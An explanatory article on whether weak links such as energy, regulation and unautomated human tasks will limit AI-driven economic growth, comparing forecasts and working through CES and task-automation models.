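# Bottleneck arguments about AI and economic growth

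## What the dispute is about

According to bottleneck arguments, artificial intelligence (AI) will raise economic growth only slowly, however capable it becomes, because production also needs things that AI does not make plentiful, such as electricity, chips, laboratory experiments, building permits, skilled people and firms that have reorganised their work. A bottleneck is an input or task whose scarcity limits output, so that more of everything else adds little. Many economists reason this way. Their critics, who include other economists and AI researchers, reply that proponents often fail to identify a constraint that would last, and that the biggest constraint on growth today is human labour, which AI might replace.

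Forecasts of economic growth from AI differ widely. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, the 7% growth that the investment manager ARK Invest considers plausible, and the growth of 20% or more that Epoch AI, a research group on AI trends, thinks possible once certain preconditions hold. The forecasters are partly answering different questions, but that does not explain the whole gap.

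### Growth rates and levels

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, as the economist Anton Korinek explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Gross world product is the same total for the whole planet. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy pointed out in an introduction to the subject that gross world product can double if people make twice as many things, or if they make the same number of things twice as valuable. In practice, growth has come from both.

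Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. A textbook formula, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also use, makes this concrete:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is TFP. The exponents mean that 1% more labour adds about 0.7% to output, and 1% more capital about 0.3%. If labour and capital both grow by 1% while output grows by 3%, the remaining 2% is growth in A. A new technology can raise GDP much more than it raises TFP, because firms also buy more machines to use it.

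People easily misjudge growth rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend starting from the level of GDP instead, by asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the yearly rate. To become twice as rich in that time, a country needs growth of only 4.7% a year. To become ten times as rich, it needs 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make it a hundred times as rich as it is now. Income per head in the most advanced economies has grown by 2% a year since 1900, which makes people about 35% richer over 15 years. Growth would also have to climb from its present rate, so if it is slow in the early years, it must later exceed the average rate needed to reach the same level.

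In this debate, explosive growth means growth in world output of 30% a year or more. The threshold comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. World output now doubles every 20 to 30 years; at 30% a year it would double every two to three years. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires real world output in one year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a crash does not count. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. Davidson's tentative probability was 30%, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

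### Who forecasts what

The best-known low estimate is from Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, in 2024. He started from a finding that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy, and assumed that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of the labour cost of each automated task, scaled by labour's share of costs, would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71% over the decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists this among 14 forecasts and records the assumptions behind most of them. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's published estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

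This estimate uses inputs from studies of 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to what much more capable systems would do. It also has little to do with bottlenecks. It is small because Acemoglu multiplied a small share of tasks by a moderate saving. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank have since applied the same method to Europe and got 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year.

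*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides the clearest evidence that economists believe in something like bottlenecks. It covered 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists put the probability of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, where even "moderate" meant AI that runs semi-autonomous laboratories and completes five-day coding tasks. They still expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. In the rapid case, which they gave a 14% chance on average, AI performs like a highly competent chief executive and robots are faster than people at nearly all industrial tasks. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%. Their written reasons included human labour holding back some sectors, decades-long lags with earlier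 technologies, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. They were far from certain, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 in the rapid case.

Moll and Imas give a higher figure, considering growth of 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They call that growth massive and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in that period. They say they are not making a forecast, although Moll has put money on a related bet.

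Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published three scenarios instead of a single number. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of work AI can affect by the share of that work in which people use it, then by the gain on each task.

| US economy at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
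| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI use that automates the task outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Growth in the substantial scenario already exceeds the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The extreme scenario would double the economy every 4.5 years if its final pace lasted, according to Anthropic's plain-language *What will our economic future look like?*. Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, likens that pace to China's rise over a quarter of a century. The comparison may be too mild, since Cunningham quotes 12% as the peak growth rate of East Asian economies in the twentieth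 century, and at that rate an economy takes about six years to double.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out rapid advances in robots, and they think their small estimate of AI's effect on research is probably too low. Some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The assumption that matters most for the bottleneck debate is that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below one, every task is essential, so even the 15.4% figure comes from a model with bottlenecks.

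Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested similar growth rates. At Davos in January 2026, he said growth of 5% to 10% was possible alongside 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. Moll and Imas cite a later interview in which he put growth at 10% to 15%.

The highest forecasts are of explosive growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that growth of 30% a year or more was possible. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), his claim refers to the end of this decade. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 30% annual growth by 2035 under its default settings, but Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not expect that rate in the United States within ten years.

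| Who | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | TFP up by at most 0.71% in total | ten years | Cunningham |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | GDP up by 1.5% in total | to 2035 | Cunningham |
| Tyler Cowen (2025) | growth up by half a point a year | coming decades | Cowen |
| OECD (2025) | labour productivity growth up by 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the US and UK | next decade | Cunningham |
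| Goldman Sachs (2023) | US labour productivity growth up by about 1.5 points a year | ten years after wide adoption | Cunningham |
| 69 economists (2025–26) | growth of 2.5% a year, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress | to 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Moll and Imas (2026) | growth of 4% to 5% a year | next 10 to 15 years | Moll and Imas |
| Anthropic's scenarios (2026) | growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | the year to 2030 | Korinek and colleagues |
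| Amodei (2026) | growth of 10% to 15% a year | unspecified | Moll and Imas |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | growth of about 18% a year | full automation within 20 years | Cunningham |
| GATE model (2025) | growth of 30% a year | by 2035 | Cunningham |
| Aschenbrenner | growth of 30% a year or more | by the end of the decade | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher (2026) | the economy doubles, which Moll and Imas read as 100% a year | the 2030s | Moll and Imas |

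Much of the spread in growth estimates comes from their assumptions. A person could consistently accept both Acemoglu's figure for an economy in which AI takes over 4.6% of tasks and Korinek and Suh's for one in which it takes over all of them. But some of the disagreement is real, and it concerns what limits the effect of capable AI on economic growth. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, yet they expect less than half the growth that Amodei does.

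### The argument and the reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote what is now the standard short statement of the bottleneck view, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025). He argues that "Human bottlenecks become more important, the more productive is AI." In his example, AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, but the pace of new treatments still depends on how fast the US drug regulator approves them. He adds that the obstacle may also be a shortage of energy, or staff who hate AI.

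Cowen also points to the Baumol effect, or cost disease: sectors whose productivity grows slowly take a rising share of spending, so they hold back overall growth more. He thinks many of these sectors, including government and universities, will be slow to use AI well. In some kinds of teamwork, the worst performer sets the level for everyone, and humans working with strong AI will soon be the worst performers. New technologies also spread more slowly than sophisticated observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years, though Cowen thinks AI will be faster. Growth in North America has stayed remarkably close to 2% a year through enormous technical change, and he admits he cannot model why. He estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, but calls this "very much a guess".

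Bottleneck arguments do not depend on doubts about the technology. Cowen says he is roughly as optimistic about AI as the people he hears from in the field. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he argues that as AI gets stronger, the weakness of everything else limits growth more.

The reply to bottleneck arguments starts from labour. As the economy grows, firms can build more machines and improve technology through research, but they cannot manufacture people. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* therefore argues that labour is probably the only key input that cannot readily grow along with output. If AI can do human work, labour becomes an accumulable input, one that firms can make or buy with output, and the main historical constraint on growth is removed. Erdil and Besiroglu add that objections based on physical limits or scarce inputs seldom include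 estimates of how much growth those limits would still permit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen.

That last claim goes too far as a description of economists, because the survey's respondents had not simply assumed weak AI. Their median forecast, which may be wrong, was still 3.5% in the rapid scenario, where robots do nearly all industrial and household tasks better than people.

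### A cap, a slower pace or a delay

The word "bottleneck" covers claims that have very different consequences for growth.

If some essential input is permanently fixed, the level of output may eventually reach a ceiling that no amount of AI can raise. How much this constrains growth before then depends on how high the ceiling is. If it were ten times today's output, an economy growing at 30% a year would take nearly nine years to reach it, so there would still be room for a burst of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu criticize bottleneck arguments for showing that a limit exists without showing that it is near.

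A constraint can also slow growth for as long as it lasts. If Cowen's drug regulator could raise the number of approvals by at most 3% a year, the supply of new medicines would still grow at 3% a year even with ten times as many candidate drugs. Approvals would keep rising without a ceiling, but their growth would not accelerate. Whether slow growth in one industry slows the whole economy depends on how badly people need that industry's product and how easily something else can replace it. The weak-link formula is used to model this relationship.

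A constraint may instead only delay growth. Building power stations and reorganising firms takes years, but the work eventually finishes. Even so, delay can greatly change the annual figures. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32.4% above its path without AI, nearly all of that gain arrives after 2027, and growth reaches 15.4%. The same gain spread evenly over forty years, the time that Cowen allows for electricity, would add about 0.7 percentage points a year, close to his guess of half a point. Someone could therefore accept the extreme scenario's eventual gain and still forecast growth that few people would notice from one year to the next.

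Cowen's examples support different claims. The teams in which the weakest member sets the level suggest a cap on what extra intelligence can achieve, while cost disease is a claim about pace. The forty years of electricity are a delay, and drug approval may be one too, because Cowen writes that it binds "until the FDA gets its act together". He also leaned towards delay in January 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day reach 2% a year and objected that there were bottlenecks. Cowen said he would tell the farmer it was going to take a long time, and that they would agree. They would have been right about the wait, but the growth did come. Moll and Imas explicitly limit their claim to timing and decline to argue about the economy of 2080 or 2100.

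Slow growth today is not enough to distinguish between a cap on output, a lasting drag on growth and a long delay, because a distant cap would not show in the first years of data and the other two would look much the same. The three claims also require different evidence. A claim of a cap requires an estimate of the ceiling as a multiple of present output. A claim of a lasting drag requires the growth rate of the scarce input and a measure of how easily it can be replaced. A claim of a delay requires a number of years and some reason to think that better AI would not shorten them. The literature describes chips, electricity, research staff, permits and consumers' tastes as bottlenecks, and each has to be judged by which of these claims it can support.

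## How a few unautomated tasks can limit the whole economy

A factory that runs out of one necessary part can't finish its products, however many of the other parts it has. Economists call tasks weak links when a product needs all of them, so that the scarcest ones limit output. In most formal bottleneck arguments about AI, economists apply this idea by treating the economy as a long list of tasks, supposing that AI becomes extremely good at some of them, and calculating how much the rest limit total output.

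### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer published an influential model of weak links, the O-ring model, in 1993. It is named after the rubber rings that sealed a joint in the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The shuttle launched in record cold, and the O-rings became brittle and leaked. Conversable Economist (2026), the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, quotes this account from an essay by Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist who also worked on Anthropic's scenarios.

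In Kremer's model, a product passes through many tasks, and each worker's skill determines the fraction of its value that survives that worker's task. The model multiplies these fractions together. If ten workers each preserve 99% of the value, the finished product keeps about 90% of it. If one of the ten preserves only 50%, the product keeps about 46%, and perfect work by the other nine would raise that only to 50%.

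Quality in this model cannot exceed 100%, but the quantity of work that machines do can keep growing, so economists who study AI usually use a different formula.

### Output as a combination of tasks

The standard choice is a CES production function, which combines inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply it to tasks:

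Y = [a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, and a₁ is a weight for that task's importance. With two equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, the exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies:

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

If both tasks start at 1, output is also 1. If AI then does ten times as much of the first task while the second stays the same, the first term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the second remains at 0.5, and output rises to 1.82. As the first task grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches 2, a ceiling set by the second task alone.

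| σ | Output when task 1 grows tenfold | Output when task 1 grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

When σ is below one, the exponent on each task is negative, so as one task becomes abundant, its term shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling set by the other task. If either task falls towards zero, its term grows without limit and output falls to zero, so both tasks are essential. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the amount of the scarcer task. At σ = 1, output still requires both tasks, but making one more abundant can raise output without limit. When σ is above one, output is possible with only one of the tasks.

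In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a single task, and a firm gives the task to a machine as soon as that is cheaper. But different tasks are hard to substitute for one another. In the May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones used radiologists as an example. There are more radiologists now, and they are paid more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their job, and cheaper scan-reading can make the other parts more valuable.

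### The Baumol effect

Falling costs also change how people divide their spending. In the two-task example with σ = 0.5, each task begins with half of all spending. Once AI does ten times as much of the first task, that task becomes so cheap that it accounts for only 9% of spending, and the second accounts for 91%. A task's share of spending also measures how much a small increase in that task raises output. At the start, 1% more of the first task adds about 0.5% to output, but afterwards it adds only about 0.09%. The first tenfold increase raised output by 82%, and a second would raise it by 9%.

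This is the Baumol effect that Cowen cites, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Agriculture and manufacturing, for example, became far more productive, and their shares of GDP fell. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

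Their model could also explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth speed up. They assume that a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while the falling price of what machines produce lowers it. In their example, these two effects balance and growth is steady. Capital receives about a third of income and workers receive about two thirds, even though the fraction of tasks workers perform shrinks toward zero.

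But this balance comes from the assumed pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues point out that automation could spread faster or slower, and that economists did not know enough to say which.

### What infinite productivity would add

The most quoted result from these models is how much richer the economy would be in the extreme case where machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti divide all tasks into a group that becomes infinitely productive and a group that stays the same. They then use the fact that, in a competitive market, each group's share of costs equals its term in the formula divided by the sum in the brackets.

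Call the first group's cost share s. Before automation, the two terms make up s and 1 − s of the bracket. Infinite productivity makes the first term vanish, because its exponent is negative, so the bracket shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Raising that to the outer power, σ/(σ−1), gives the change in output:

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5 the outer exponent is 1, so infinite software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. At σ = 0.3 the gain is under 1%.

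Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and assigning half of that to cognitive work makes s one third. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by 19%, which Jones and Tonetti round down to 18%. In their most extreme case, people do only 5% of tasks and machines are infinitely productive at the other 95%. If those automated tasks also make up 95% of costs, output rises to 3.6 times its starting level.

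| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) | All but 5% of tasks (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | 8,000 times |
| 0.9 | +20% | 38 times | 512 billion times |

These are one-off gains in the level of output. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth during that time, and growth would then return to its previous rate.

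The software result is fairly robust, because a sector with 2% of costs has little effect unless σ is close to one. The other results are much more sensitive to σ. The gain from cognitive work equals about a decade of ordinary growth at σ = 0.3, but output more than triples at σ = 0.75. Jones also says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects, but few people would call the effect modest at σ = 0.5. If the links have equal cost shares, the formula gives a 6.7-fold increase in output at that value, compared with a 2.3-fold increase at σ = 0.3.

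### How easily tasks replace one another

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 in their January 2026 slides and 0.3 in their March paper. By July, a critical blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), gave their value as 0.2. With these values, the formula's result for infinite cognitive work falls from 50% to 19% to 11%.

The revisions probably also explain why the same figure is described differently. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay gives a 19% gain from replacing half of all economic inputs, whereas the March paper gets about the same gain from a third of GDP. The formula produces both results, with σ at 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

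Direct estimates of σ between tasks are rare, so Jones and Tonetti rely mainly on a related number, the elasticity between capital and labour. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They attribute that high figure to publication bias, comparing countries with one another, and leaving out the equation that describes how firms choose their capital. They estimate that the average would be 0.3 without these problems. Jones and Tonetti also cite two recent papers, one estimating 0.5 to 0.7 and the other 0.4 to 0.5.

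They treat these numbers as an upper bound on σ. When wages rise, firms can use relatively more of what machines already make, and they can also give machines some tasks that people used to do. The measured elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, while σ covers only the first. So if the true capital–labour elasticity is 0.5, σ should be lower.

Korinek and colleagues base their value of 0.5 on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one. The estimates may differ partly because studies define tasks differently. Narrow steps in making one product should be harder to substitute for each other than whole products are. For example, a household can replace a restaurant meal with a film at home, but a hospital cannot replace anaesthesia with extra accounting.

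The shift to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic suggested a very different range. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an estimate by the researcher Matthew Barnett, who used a language model to classify about 34% of tasks as doable remotely. A thousandfold increase in the remote workforce would multiply output by 300 if σ = 10, but by only 1.5 to 3 if σ = 0.5.

The high figure is a poor guide here. The pandemic showed that many people could do the same task from another place, but that is weak evidence about whether extra remote work can replace nursing or plumbing.

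On this evidence, the elasticity is much more likely to be below one than above it, at least for the tasks within a production process. But nobody has observed what happens when the cost of a third of all work falls to zero. Researchers estimate elasticities from ordinary changes in wages and prices, and the CES function keeps the elasticity constant however far costs fall. If cognitive work cost nothing, people might find uses for it that are hard to imagine at today's prices, or they might run out of uses sooner than the estimates imply. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5, a difference well within the uncertainty, increases the gain from 19% to 50%.

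### The example of computers

Computers are the closest historical parallel to a technology with almost unlimited productivity at some tasks. Jones writes that a desktop computer now gives people about 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a routine calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. US growth stayed near its 150-year average of 2% a year.

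Business spending on computing is more informative than the growth rate. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US private business sector income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, so its price must have fallen even faster than its use grew. This is what we would expect if σ is below one, and Jones and Tonetti suggest the same could happen with AI.

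The decline is surprisingly small, though. If the cost of the tasks computers do fell a hundredfold relative to other things, a modest drop by the standards of computing, their share of spending would fall by a factor of 25 with σ = 0.3 and a fixed list of tasks. That would take it from 4.3% to less than 0.2%, but the actual share is still 3.0%. Either computing is easier to substitute for other inputs than σ = 0.3 implies, or computers kept taking on new work as they became cheaper. The second is surely a large part of the answer, since businesses streamed far less video and trained far fewer neural networks in 2000 than they do today. The computer data therefore support the weak-link formula, but they also show that applying it to a fixed list of tasks can be misleading.

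Steady growth is ambiguous evidence too. In slides from February 2026, Jones raises the possibility that electricity, engines and semiconductors kept growth from slowing down. If so, computers may have contributed a great deal to growth that would otherwise have fallen below 2%. The record shows that a huge improvement in one input need not make growth accelerate, but not how slow growth would have been without it.

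### What the formula leaves out

The infinite-automation formula holds nearly everything constant, as the people who use it acknowledge. Jones and Tonetti's January slides list two of its assumptions, that AI improves a fixed set of tasks and that it has no effect on the production of new ideas. Some of the formula's other omissions change the answer even if no more tasks are ever automated.

The largest of these is the movement of workers and capital. When cognitive work becomes infinitely productive, the formula leaves the amount of all other work unchanged, which assumes that former accountants and programmers don't move into it. In practice many would look for other jobs, and firms would build more equipment.

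In the cognitive-work example at σ = 0.3, workers in cognitive jobs, workers in other jobs and owners of capital each receive a third of income. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in output would rise from 19% to 48%. If firms then added machines and buildings until capital earned its old rate of return, output would reach about 2.7 times its starting level.

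That last figure is too optimistic for any short period. A software engineer may struggle to become an electrician, and equipping a doubled physical workforce would take years of construction. But it means that AI could add more than the 19% by automating cognitive work, even if weak links strongly limit output.

Anthropic's scenarios include these adjustments. Displaced cognitive workers look for jobs in other occupations, and the supply of capital grows as its return rises. In the extreme scenario, the tasks that AI performs make up about 18% of all costs. With the same σ of 0.5, the static formula would give a gain of only 22% even if productivity on those tasks were infinite, compared with 32.4% in the scenario. In the model, the adjustment leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed by 2030.

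Jones made a similar point in an earlier paper on income differences between countries, *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links*. He warned that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than one might expect, because possibilities for substitution reduce them.

New goods are harder to fit into the model. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks and count inventions as new procedures for old ones. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This assumption matters because if all tasks are essential, adding one can reduce output by creating another possible bottleneck, whereas in practice people ignore a new product unless it improves on what they had. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which inventors create new varieties of goods that need new tasks. They report that this made the model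 much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, but they left a full treatment to later research.

Machines can also help people with the scarce tasks without taking them over. The economist Dominic Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out (Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*). In the model, either a person or a machine performs each task, so a better computer never makes a worker better at the task itself. If a nurse with an AI assistant can look after more patients, a weak link becomes stronger while remaining a human job. Coey adds that the model spreads innovation across all tasks in the same way, although inventors would have intense incentives to work on the bottlenecks. Jones agrees about the incentive, since he argues that weak links are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns. Inventors may not succeed,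 though. Teachers and carers have made up a rising share of costs for decades, and nobody has yet found a way to make them as productive as car factories.

Finally, automation can spread to the remaining tasks, a possibility the formula excludes by assumption. Historical evidence suggests this has been the main source of progress. Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if US businesses had kept adopting better machines after 1950, but only for tasks that machines already did in 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The exact figure is uncertain, because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks were automated in each decade, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. Still, the pattern follows from the weak-link mechanism, because when machines improve only on a fixed set of tasks, the tasks they cannot do soon limit growth.

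How far automation spreads therefore matters more in the long run than how good machines become at any one task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which firms collect ever more data on every task, and machines eventually do all of them. In that model, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income approaches 100% even though tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also allow automation to spread, and their results depend heavily on whether some essential tasks always need people.

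Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is too strong, since a shortage of electricity would limit output through the same formula as a shortage of nurses. But a growing economy can build more power stations, while it can't expand nursing in the same way unless machines learn to do nurses' work.

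## What happens when automation reaches the remaining tasks

Jones and Tonetti use the US record of automation since 1950 to estimate how quickly machines might take over the remaining human work. Their paper adds dates to an argument that earlier economists mostly left theoretical. It is still being revised, and the figures below come from Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, except for a few from Jones's later slides. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a newer Version 0.5.

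### Measuring past automation

Nobody keeps a record of which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated this using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and compiles reports. They asked it to list at least 100 tasks essential to an industry, such as attaching tyres or managing a car factory. Each task had to be one that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers.

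By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing. The rate was 4.2% in computer manufacturing and 1.6% in retail.

In the model, the switch from worker to machine adds nothing to productivity when it happens, because a firm switches at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti therefore write:

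TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better goods. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti start with labour productivity, which grew 2.3% a year after adjusting for labour's share of income. They then subtract the growth that came from people concentrating on fewer tasks, which puts more labour into each one. At σ = 0.3, a 1.7% yearly fall in the number of human tasks accounts for 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points, leaving a baseline of about −0.1%. Almost all of the 1.2% annual TFP growth must then have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

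The words "at least" depend on the assumption that the tasks machines take over use as much labour as the average remaining task, or more. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as chess, is often easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for them.

The same equation yields their estimate that 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if automation had stopped spreading in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at their old tasks, but weak links would have pushed capital's share of income from 35% to almost nothing by 2023, so the improvements would have added less to TFP growth each year. Capital's actual share in 2023 was 42%. In industries where the data begin in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

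The result depends on ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation. If the true rate were half as high, baseline growth would explain up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points, and the lower bound on the machines' advantage would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. A twofold error seems quite possible when a language model judges how much of factory management was automatic in 1957. With the original rate and σ = 0.5, the loss comes to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which will show how consistent ChatGPT's answers are but not whether they are right.

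### Automation that speeds up automation

Jones and Tonetti then let the process feed on itself. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output. A fixed share of that output pays for research, which produces more ideas. They call this a flywheel. New ideas arrive according to the formula

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

where R is research spending, Q is the stock of existing ideas and q is a constant. They set λ at 1 and φ at −2, so ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research spending.

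They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant 2% growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

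Infinite income is impossible, so the equations must stop describing a real economy at some point. But growth has to pass 30% a year before income becomes infinite. The best-known recent model of weak links therefore produces explosive growth within about 35 years if machines everywhere start to improve like computers.

The simulated dates have moved between drafts. Jones presented the earlier results in February and newer ones in May.

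| | January and February | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Historical patterns:** income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Income above trend in 2080 | 55% | 35% | 38% |
| **Machines improve like computers:** growth at the start | – | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13% |
| Income in 2050 compared with trend | – | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

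The slow results for the next few decades have barely changed, while the fast ones have become much faster. The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the normal US rate. The economy did not behave that way in the early 2020s, so the simulation's dates are best read as years after machines everywhere begin to improve the way computers do. On that reading, growth nears 10% about twenty years after that change.

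### Whether any tasks are left at the end

What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti consider three cases.

If machines eventually do everything, people no longer limit output and growth explodes. All income goes to the owners of capital. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. Workers then receive all the income, an extreme case of the Baumol effect. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, capital's share of income stays near 37%, and growth may settle down or explode, depending on the model's other parameters. In *Data-Driven Automation*, for example, labour's share of tasks declines more and more slowly, yet growth still becomes explosive once firms can accumulate capital, while wages stagnate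 in the long run.

If automation follows historical patterns, these three futures look the same for the next 75 years. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines keep taking over 1.7% of the remainder each year, the human share will take about 109 years to fall to 3%. Automation speeds up in the simulation, which shortens that time, but whether machines can do the last 3% of tasks makes no difference until the economy gets close to that point. Whether kindergartens will always need human teachers therefore hardly affects growth before 2100 if automation keeps its old pace, but it matters by the 2050s if automation moves at the pace of computers.

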